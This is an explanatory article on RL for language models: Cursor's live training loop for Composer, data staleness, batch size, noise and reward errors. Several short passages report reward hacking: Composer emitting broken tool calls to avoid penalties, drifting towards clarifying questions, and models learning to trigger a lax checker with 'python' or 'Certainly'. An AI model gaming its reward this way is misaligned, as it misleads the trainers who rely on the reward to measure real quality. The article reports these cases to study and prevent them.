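# On-policy and off-policy training with noisy online rewards, and the risk of over-optimisation

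## The training loop and the difference between on-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number, and a training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The data are on-policy when the responses come from the version of the model about to be updated, and off-policy when they come from an older version or a different model. Generating fresh data takes a lot of compute, so many large training systems use slightly old data, and how much harm this does is not fully settled.

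Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training loop. Cursor serves a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) to its users, and software in the editor records what they do with the output. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into reward signals, which the trainer uses to update all the weights. Cursor then runs regression tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

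Coding models are usually trained in simulation, where it is far easier to model the computer accurately than the user. Training with real users removes the error that comes from simulating them.

Jackson and colleagues write that the short cycle keeps the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy". Even then, they say, the objective is noisy, and progress shows only with large batches. They add that off-policy training would create further difficulty and raise the chance of over-optimising behaviours "past the point where they stop improving the objective".

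As evidence, the post reports an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. With Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Still, the figures are some evidence that the loop as a whole improves the product. They are not evidence for or against the claim about over-optimisation, because the post reports no experiment comparing training on fresh data with training on old data.

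### From a reaction to a change in the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy because it gives each possible response a probability. A rollout is one response, or one whole attempt at a task, that the model generates for training. For a coding agent, a single rollout may include many file reads, commands and edits. The reward is the numerical score given to the rollout.

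Training tries to raise the average reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the direction in which the weights should move. In its simplest form, which goes by the name REINFORCE, it is

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. The prompt is x and the response is y. The policy π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ answers x with y. R(x, y) is the reward for that response, and b(x) is the baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward on this prompt. The difference R(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. E is an average over prompts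 and over responses that the policy generates with its current weights.

The term ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the response more probable. The update therefore raises the response's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The baseline does reduce noise. Without it, an update would still raise the probability of a response that scored 0.6 on a prompt where the model usually scores 0.9, and only the stronger updates towards higher-scoring responses would correct the error, after many samples.

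A common baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If four attempts to fix a bug receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each failure has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3.

A live product makes this harder, since a user normally sees one response and reacts once. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the problem in an open reproduction of an earlier Cursor loop, which trained the editor's Tab completions and used the user's acceptance of a suggestion as the reward. With one response per request, there was no group to compare, so the RLinf team dropped the group method and accepted noisier advantages. Their small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of ten, but another language model judged the responses in place of users, so the result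 shows little about live feedback. Jackson and colleagues do not specify which baseline Composer's live loop uses.

The trainer cannot compute the average E exactly, so it estimates E from a batch of rollouts. It then moves the weights by the estimated gradient times the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Some trainers split the batch into mini-batches and take a step after each one.

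The distinction between fresh and old data depends on the condition inside E. The formula holds for responses that the policy generates with its current weights. After a single step the weights are different, so a response from before the step is, strictly speaking, a sample from a different policy. A trainer can reweight old responses to allow for this, within limits.

How much the other policy differs depends on the size of the steps, and researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For responses sampled from a policy q, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under q to its probability under a second policy p. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if q starts editing at once in half of all sessions and asks a question first in the other half, its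 divergence is about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) from a policy that splits 60 to 40, and about 0.51 nats from one that splits 90 to 10. The order of the policies matters, so swapping them in the last comparison gives 0.37 nats.

Engineers use KL divergence for two purposes, each involving a different pair of policies. Many trainers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to what it was before reinforcement learning. Engineers also use KL divergence to measure the gap between the policy that generated the data and the policy now in training. A large value of one need not mean a large value of the other, since a model trained only on data from its current policy can still move far from its starting point. In both cases, the trainer has to estimate the divergence from samples. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team prefers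 the plain average of log-ratios to a popular alternative whose estimates become extremely variable when the two policies are far apart.

### Online is not the same as on-policy

Online training collects new rollouts as it runs, while offline training uses a dataset collected beforehand. On-policy and off-policy describe which model generated the rollouts. The behaviour policy is the version that generated them, and the learner policy is the version that the trainer is updating now. The data are on-policy if these versions are the same and off-policy otherwise. Staleness is the number of updates the learner has made since the version that generated the data.

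So online data can perfectly well be off-policy. They are whenever the learner has moved on while the rollouts were under way. The main arrangements form a rough scale of age:

| Arrangement | Where the rollouts come from | Staleness | Online? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | The learner's current version | Zero | Yes | Yes |
| Lagged online reinforcement learning | Versions a few updates back | Small, often with a cap | Yes | No |
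| Replay of old rollouts | A store that mixes many past versions | As large as the store allows | Usually | No |
| Offline preference training | A fixed set of better and worse answers, sometimes from other models | Grows with every update; undefined for another model's answers | No | No |

Engineers' labels do not always match this scale. The system in *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, belongs in the second row because it discards any rollout more than one optimiser step old, although the report describes a replay buffer, which suggests the third row.

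Staleness depends on how much the learner has changed since a rollout was generated, not on the rollout's age in hours. A five-hour-old rollout has a staleness of zero if the learner has not been updated in that time, which is how a product with slow users can have fresh data. Cursor's live loop sits at or near the top row. Its exact position depends on how many updates the trainer makes in each cycle, which Jackson and colleagues do not report. The first update on a new batch is on-policy, and any later update on the same batch is slightly off-policy.

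Cursor also runs a separate kind of training. Most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions, with one set of machines generating rollouts while another updated the weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls this regime highly asynchronous and describes several measures to limit how off-policy the samples become. Cursor therefore tolerates some off-policy data in this loop, although it warns about such data in the other.

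### Where the mismatch comes from

In a live product, the most obvious delay is the wait for user feedback. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents do more work in the background and people check in only every few hours. The data becomes stale only if the trainer keeps updating the model during the wait.

Reusing a batch also makes the data off-policy. After generating a large batch, a trainer can take several steps on it, and from the second step onwards the model differs from the version that generated the data. Lambert puts common practice at one to four steps per batch, though DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, uses sixteen. The open model family Tülu 3 was trained with four steps per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep the training stable.

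Asynchronous generation makes the training data more off-policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) defines the synchronous arrangement as one where the machines generate a complete batch under a frozen policy and the trainer waits for all of it. In the asynchronous arrangement, generation and training run at the same time. Finished rollouts go into a pool, and some of the rollouts the trainer draws from it come from earlier versions of the policy.

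Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split this lag into two parts that add up exactly to the total. Generation staleness is the number of updates made while the rollout is still being generated, averaged over its tokens. Waiting staleness is the number made after it has finished, while it sits in the pool. The split is useful because much of the waiting is avoidable. When the generating machines outpace the trainer, a backlog builds up, and each update makes every rollout in it one step older. The trainer is already busy all the time, so it gains nothing from the surplus.

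Many systems replace the model's weights during a long rollout so that the later tokens come from more recent weights. The response is then a mix of tokens from different versions of the model, and no single behaviour policy generated all of it. A language model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and after a weight change those results belong to the old weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the cache before generation resumes. Motif 3's engineers kept the old cache, so their later tokens came from new weights working on old intermediate results, a combination that matches no version of the model exactly. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generating machine finish its current small batch before it loads new weights.

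One source of mismatch remains even at a staleness of zero. Laboratories generate text with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with separate software. Both programs load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and at different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that rollouts that count as on-policy are therefore off-policy for the trainer. The differences are usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) documents that at some positions the two programs assign the highest probability to different tokens.

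The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network. Cursor's engineers record which sub-networks the inference engine used and make the trainer use most of the same ones. They also found that a faster, approximate form of division in one low-precision format made training diverge after about a hundred steps.

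The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model with about 500 billion parameters, allows a rough comparison of numerical error with staleness. Just after a restart, when the weights that generated the rollouts were current, the KL divergence between the generating and training sides was 0.000087 nats per token. During normal asynchronous training, with tokens on average five versions old, the median was 0.00022. The gap without staleness was therefore about two fifths as large as the usual one. KL values do not subtract cleanly, so this ratio is not an exact measure of numerical error's share. The proportion may also be quite different elsewhere, since this is one run whose engineers had already worked to reduce the numerical part. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides the mismatch into a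 numerical part that stays roughly fixed through training and a part that changes with the trainer.

### Why laboratories accept stale data

Perfectly fresh data would mean waiting for the slowest rollout in each batch. In the Beam run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. If rollout times were independent, 87% of batches of only 100 rollouts would contain at least one that took over an hour, and everything else would have to wait for it. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

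*Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a general-purpose open training system, describes how most of the processors that generate text sit idle until the last rollout finishes. The trainer sits idle too, because it needs the complete batch. Tasks with long contexts or many tool calls spend much of their time waiting like this. An asynchronous system uses that time to start on later batches while the last rollout finishes.

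Saving time this way has side effects. Short rollouts finish first, so a trainer that takes them in order of arrival will see mostly short ones at the start and may learn a false link between length and reward. Solar Open 2's engineers took length into account when choosing batches for this reason. Caps on staleness help keep the data fresh but lose some of the saved time, since a tight cap forces either the trainer or the rollout generator to wait. Li and colleagues found that loose caps slowed early learning in their runs. *ReFlow* (2026) calls this trade-off the staleness dilemma: more staleness keeps the hardware busier, but beyond some point reduced learning per rollout, or instability, cancels the gain.

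Instability is easy to confuse with two other ways such training can fail. Overshoot happens when the objective is sound but the data describe an earlier state of the model, so training keeps strengthening a behaviour that has already reached its best level. Jackson and colleagues associate this risk with off-policy data. Optimisation of a faulty proxy happens when the measured reward keeps rising but performance on the real goal does not. For example, Composer was trained on nearly fresh data but began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor's pipeline was discarding those examples. Collapse is an abrupt, severe fall in the training reward itself, and according to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), the numerical mismatch between the two pieces of software can be enough to cause it.

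## Noisy rewards and why batches must be large

A developer may delete a good edit because a customer cancelled the feature, or keep a bad one because nobody has run the tests yet. In both cases, the reward doesn't reflect the edit's quality. Sampling adds more noise, because the requests in a batch are a random selection of what users might have asked, and each response is a random selection of what the model might have written.

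### Random noise and systematic error

Errors like these are random noise if they are unrelated to how the model behaved, but systematic if they consistently favour one habit. Composer's reward had a systematic error for a time. It never penalised the model for code it hadn't written, so asking a clarifying question was always safer than making a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues had to change the reward function to stop the editing rate from falling.

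Averaging over a batch reduces only the random part. If B independent rewards each have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√B. Suppose users keep 70% of edits, and each edit gets a reward of 1 if kept and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is then √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. The average will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points with 100 edits, 0.46 points with 10,000, and 0.046 points with a million.

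Suppose the reward also overrates every response that ends with a question by 3 points. That error is the same at all three sizes. With 100 interactions it is hard to distinguish from the random error, but with a million it is about 65 times as large, so training will reliably strengthen the habit.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected squared error of a batch gradient in the same way, into a squared bias plus a variance divided by the batch size B. A larger batch therefore reduces the variance term but not the bias.

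The 1/√B rule also holds only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight attempts at the same problem. At that correlation, eight attempts average out the checker's errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. Some of the correlation may come from hard problems being hard on every attempt. Several reactions from one developer working on one project probably have correlated errors too.

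### The gradient noise scale

We can work out how large a batch should be by comparing the noise in the gradient with the gradient itself. Each sample contributes a gradient equal to its advantage times ∇ log π. Let G be the expected value of this gradient, and let V be the sum of the variances of its entries. The average gradient over B independent samples then has an expected squared distance of V/B from G.

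McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed the following ratio as a guide to batch size:

N = V / |G|²

Here |G|² is the squared length of the mean gradient. N is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which the noise in the averaged gradient is about as large as the mean gradient.

The link to training progress comes from asking how much one step improves the objective. Let ε be the step size, or learning rate. If the objective were a flat slope, the average gain would be ε|G|², and the noise would make no difference, because it averages to zero. But the objective curves, so a long step overshoots, and the loss from this grows with the squared length of the step. The noise makes the step longer: the squared length of the estimated gradient is |G|² + V/B on average. With a curvature of h, which for simplicity is the same in every direction,

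expected gain = ε|G|² − ½hε²(|G|² + V/B)

The step size that makes this largest is ε = (1/h) / (1 + N/B). Putting it back into the formula gives

best expected gain = (largest possible gain) / (1 + N/B)

where the largest possible gain is |G|²/2h, the result of a step along the exact gradient. A batch of N samples achieves half of it. A batch a tenth as large achieves 9%, and one ten times as large achieves 91%.

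The rule assumes that the engineer tunes the step size to the batch. If the step size stays at 1/h, which is right for a noiseless gradient, the gain becomes the maximum times (1 − N/B). For any batch smaller than N, the gain is negative and the model gets worse on average. A team that sees progress only with large batches may therefore be using a step size that is too large for smaller ones.

The calculation also assumes that the objective curves equally in all directions, which real objectives do not, and it covers only the next step. McCandlish and colleagues call many of their assumptions unfounded and justify the formula by how well it predicts experimental results.

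The noise scale also helps predict how bias affects the direction of a step. Wei and colleagues measure direction by the cosine of the angle between the batch gradient and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its average is approximately c/√(1 + N/B), where c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. If bias limits c to 0.8, a batch of N samples reaches an average cosine of about 0.57, and no batch size can raise the average above 0.8. The bias in their study comes from a model that estimates advantages, but bias from a faulty reward would enter the formula in the same way.

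### Large batches save updates, not samples

Suppose a trainer has N samples. One step using all of them achieves 50% of the largest possible gain. Ten small steps using N/10 samples each achieve 9% per step, for a total of about 91%, as long as the steps are small enough that the gradient barely changes. A single step would need 10N samples to achieve 91%.

McCandlish and colleagues extend this to a whole training run. With batch size B and noise scale N, the number of updates needed to reach a given score is proportional to 1 + N/B, and the number of samples to 1 + B/N. Doubling the batch roughly halves the updates and needs almost no extra data when B is well below N, but it doubles the data and saves almost no updates when B is well above N. At B = N, the run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples.

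On this account, a larger batch never reduces the amount of data needed. It helps when updates are few or take a lot of work, and both are true of Cursor's live loop. Each cycle takes about five hours, so there are fewer than five a day, and each needs its own regression tests and deployment. Meanwhile, users supply data continuously. Cursor could split a cycle's data into many small updates, but only the first would be fully on-policy.

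Earlier work also suggests that the noise scale in that loop is large. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that sparse rewards and long tasks would raise it. They also found that it typically grew tenfold or more during training, because the gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise remains. Both points apply to an agent that is already good and gets one reaction from the user after a long task. But Jackson and colleagues don't report a noise scale, and they give the size of a cycle in tokens rather than interactions, so nobody outside Cursor can check how large the batches need to be.

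### Detecting a better model

Jackson and colleagues do not report what share of edits persisted before the change in the A/B test of Composer 1.5, so a hypothetical baseline is needed to illustrate the size of the effect. If the share was 70% and the 2.28% gain is relative, the new share is about 71.6%, a difference of 0.016.

A common standard for such tests is 5% significance and 80% power: the test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and should detect a real one of this size 80% of the time. The number of interactions needed in each arm is approximately

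n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting share, d is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two percentages. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.016 (0.01596 before rounding), n is about 12,900.

If twenty successive checkpoints contributed equally to the gain, each raised the share by about 0.08 points. Detecting an effect one-twentieth as large takes 20² = 400 times as many interactions, or about 5.2 million per arm. At 100,000 tokens per interaction (another guess), testing one checkpoint would take about a trillion tokens across both arms, whereas a whole cycle collects billions. Real tests would need more, since reactions from the same user are not independent.

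Training does not need batches of 5 million. An A/B test has to determine which of two finished models is better, whereas a training step only has to move the model in a direction that somewhat increases expected reward, and the errors of successive steps partly cancel. Training can therefore improve the model steadily even when no single update produces a measurable gain. In both cases, halving the error takes four times as much data.

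### Baselines and repeated attempts

Reducing the variance of each sample, for example by subtracting a baseline b from the reward R, lowers the noise scale, so a smaller batch can estimate the gradient equally precisely. The noise that a sample adds depends mainly on the average of (R − b)². With rewards of 0 and 1 and a 70% success rate, this average is 0.7 without a baseline and 0.21 with a baseline of 0.7. At a 90% success rate, a baseline of 0.9 reduces it from 0.9 to 0.09.

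These figures assume that ∇ log π is about equally long for successes and failures. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best baseline without that assumption. This baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with longer gradients. It equals the plain average when the data is on-policy and the gradients are equally long.

The common baseline, the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, is itself noisy. With G attempts per prompt, that noise multiplies the variance of the advantage by G/(G − 1). The variance doubles with two attempts, but rises by only a third with four and about 7% with sixteen, so most of the benefit of adding attempts comes from the first few. A group in which every attempt gets the same reward produces no gradient. At a 70% success rate, that happens to about a quarter of groups of four.

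Live traffic rarely provides such groups, because a user normally sees only one response. Cursor could generate four responses and show one, but the other three would get no reaction. Showing all four would make users grade them, so their reactions would be less natural.

One alternative is to use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, but this ignores that some requests are harder than others. If half the requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the variance of the reward is 0.21 around the batch average, compared with 0.17 around each request's own success rate. The extra noise is modest here, but it grows as the requests' success rates differ more.

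Another alternative is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the response so far. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, has a critic and can work with one response per prompt, whereas Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt instead. Critics make mistakes, so relying heavily on their predictions to calculate the advantage makes it less noisy but biased.

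Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, PPO generally did better with small batches. At 256 responses per update, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its critic, and at about 1,000 it overtook the version that relied on its critic most. In a harder setting, where a 4-billion-parameter model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 responses per update, the largest batch they tried.

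The terminal comparison used only one training run per setting, but the pattern matches the theory. A critic reduces noise but adds some bias, so it helps most when noise is the larger problem. A live coding agent is a good candidate for a critic because its tasks are long and it produces one response per request, though Cursor's batches may be large enough to make a critic unnecessary.

### Batch-size experiments on language models

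McCandlish and colleagues tested their formula by training image classifiers, small language models and game-playing agents at many batch sizes, tuning the step size separately for each. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, over a range from 20 images to more than 10 million game observations. For the largest task, the full version of Dota 2, they could not run the whole comparison, so they used the batch size the Dota 2 team had trained with as a lower limit. They did not test reinforcement learning on language models.

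Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, doubt that the noise scale can reliably replace direct measurement of the useful batch size. They measured it directly during the pretraining of the OLMo language models and found that it began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and then enlarging them, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. Pretraining has no rewards, however, so the result may not carry over to training with noisy rewards.

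Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent ran the closest test in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition maths with GRPO. They sampled eight responses per prompt and varied the number of prompts per update, keeping the hardware fixed. The table shows what each setting needed to reach a score of about 77%.

| Prompts per update | Updates | Responses | Hours |
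|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 prompts cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the run used the same amount of data. Training time fell much less, and only because the hardware generates text more efficiently when it handles many responses at once. Beyond 1,024 prompts, the run needed 60% more data and took longer.

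Li, Wang and colleagues did not measure the noise scale, but their gradient lengths allow a rough estimate. While noise dominates, the length of a batch gradient should fall in proportion to B to the power −0.5, where B is the batch size. The measured exponent was −0.468 for batches of up to 1,024 prompts. From 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, the length fell by 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise. Both figures fit a noise scale of very roughly 30,000 responses.

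With that value, the formula predicts that batches of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 prompts need about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as much data as a batch of 128. The actual ratios were 1, 1.6 and 1.6. The formula gets the size of the effect about right, but it predicts a gradual rise, whereas the actual ratio jumped between 1,024 and 2,048 prompts and then stayed flat. The team scored the model only at widely spaced checkpoints, which could hide a gradual rise, and imperfect tuning of the learning rate could have caused part of the jump.

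Tuning the learning rate mattered a great deal. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, training needed 67% more data. The Tencent runs used Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. For plain gradient steps, the best step size at small batches grows in proportion to the batch size, B. Noisy gradients shrink by a factor of √B as the batch grows, so Adam's division already enlarges the step by √B, and the learning rate needs to grow only by the other √B. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends the same square-root scaling.

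The guide uses "batch size" for the number of problems, not responses, which can confuse comparisons between reports. In the Tencent experiments, the total number of responses mattered most, and runs with 128 prompts and eight responses each learned at about the same rate as runs with 64 prompts and sixteen responses each. The team also ran PPO with one response per prompt, which is closer to live traffic. In those runs, the learning curves stayed aligned from 256 to 2,048 responses per update and separated at 4,096.

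Batch size may also affect how good the model eventually becomes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and fitted curves in which the pass rate rises with compute and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling was 0.605 with a batch size of 512, 0.610 with 768 and 0.645 with 2,048.

Three repeat runs with a batch size of 768 suggested an error margin of about 0.02, so the first two ceilings are indistinguishable, while the third is probably a real improvement. But the largest batch took about 10,900 GPU-hours to reach half of its eventual gain, compared with 2,500 for the batch of 768. Runs with smaller batches looked better early on, then stopped improving on outside benchmarks even as their scores on held-out training problems rose.

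The noise-scale formula describes training speed, so it does not explain why larger batches would reach a higher ceiling. One possible explanation is that, with a constant learning rate, a model keeps fluctuating around the optimum instead of settling, and a larger batch reduces the fluctuations. Lowering the learning rate late in training might have the same effect. Another option is to increase the batch size during training, as in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), which uses small batches while the model's behaviour is changing quickly and larger ones as it stabilises.

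All these experiments used rewards that were nearly always correct. The noise in them came from the choice of prompts and responses, and a user's reaction adds more noise.

### Experiments with wrong rewards

Researchers usually study reward errors on maths and coding tasks, where they can start from correct rewards and corrupt a known share of them. Suppose the correct reward is 1 or 0. A false positive rewards a bad response, and a false negative rejects a good one. If these errors occur at random with rates f₊ and f₋, the average observed reward for a response with correct reward r is

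f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) × r

The baseline removes the constant f₊, leaving the correct signal multiplied by J = 1 − f₊ − f₋, known as Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in these terms. When J is positive, the average gradient points in the right direction but is shorter. When J is zero, the average gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. When J is negative, the average gradient points in the opposite direction, so training makes the model worse.

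Reward errors multiply the average gradient by J but barely change the noise, so the noise scale grows by a factor of about 1/J², and the batch must grow by the same factor to keep the same precision. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7 and the batch must be about twice as large. If both error rates are 30%, J is 0.4 and the batch must be about six times as large.

If the error rates are known, which they aren't in a live product, the trainer can correct the reward by subtracting f₊ and dividing by J. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports tests of this correction, and of a second one that needs only the false-negative rate, on maths tasks with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Both improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. Dividing by J restores the length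 of the average gradient but increases the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't replace a bigger batch.

The damage from random errors depends on how they are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they picked a random share of the groups of attempts at each step and reversed every test result in them. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with correct tests.

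Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point on average, from a clean score of 89, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors in individual attempts did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 89.1 with errors in whole groups, 86.4 with errors in single attempts and 85.4 with errors in single test results, compared with 90.0 for clean training. Most of these settings had only two runs.

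GRPO's arithmetic may explain why reversing individual rewards does more harm than reversing whole groups. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, where p is the share of groups reversed. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no gradient. Reversing just one makes a correct attempt look like the only failure, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6. Errors in live feedback also arrive one response at a time, although this magnification would not occur without groups.

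Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review gave widely varying results. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and found drops of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The type of error also matters, even when J is the same. At a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, against 20.8 with clean rewards.

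The heavy use of Qwen models is a weakness in this literature. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. There is evidence that many of the test questions were in the model's earlier training data, though researchers still disagree about what caused the gain from random rewards. A Qwen model's ability to learn from bad rewards may therefore depend partly on its earlier training.

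*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines systematic errors, using wrong answer keys that come from a model's own mistakes and so reward errors the model is already inclined to make. Gupta and Joshi report that these keys lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The second correction, which works for random errors, failed on these systematic ones even with the true error rates.

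Errors that the model can learn to trigger are worse, and training on them is a form of reward hacking. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments on simple arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 85.6% of problems when trained with clean rewards. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it accepted responses opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because its advantage was too small for training to reinforce it.

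## What older data does to the gradient estimate

Even with a perfectly accurate reward, a plain average over a batch gives the right gradient only if the batch contains each behaviour about as often as the current model produces it. On-policy sampling ensures this. If the model now asks a clarifying question in 20% of sessions, about 20% of fresh rollouts contain one, so the average needs no correction.

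Suppose instead that the rollouts come from an older version that asked a question in half of its sessions. A batch of 1,000 then contains about 500 sessions with a question, but the current model would produce about 200. A plain average gives these sessions two and a half times the influence they should have.

With older data, subtracting a baseline also changes the average gradient, because ∇ log π no longer averages to zero over the responses. Its average instead points back towards the older policy that generated them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that an unweighted update therefore pulls the model towards the older policy at points in a response where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes it further away where the expected advantage is negative, regardless of how good the individual tokens are.

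### The importance ratio

The trainer can restore the right proportions by giving each rollout a weight. The importance ratio is the probability of a response under the learner policy π divided by its probability under the behaviour policy μ:

w(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

In the example, a session with a question gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and any other session gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 500 sessions with a question then count as 200 and the other 500 count as 800, which matches the current model's 20/80 split.

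Weighting works in general because the older probability cancels. For any quantity f(y), such as the advantage times ∇ log π,

Σ μ(y | x) · w(y) · f(y) = Σ π(y | x) · f(y)

where both sums run over all possible responses. The left side is the weighted average over the older model's responses, and the right side is the average over the current model's. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, on a condition that Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state explicitly: the older policy must give some probability to every response that the current policy can produce. If the older model could never have written a response, no batch contains it, and no weight can bring it back.

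A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition usually holds in theory, unless the sampler drops the least likely tokens. In practice, a tiny probability can be almost as bad as zero. Suppose the current model runs the tests before editing in 10% of sessions, but the older one did so in only one in a million. Each such session in the older data has a weight of 100,000, and only about one in every hundred batches of 10,000 sessions contains one. The other 99 batches contain no information about running the tests first. In the batch that does, that one session has over 90% of the total weight. The estimate is right on average over many batches but badly wrong in any one of them.

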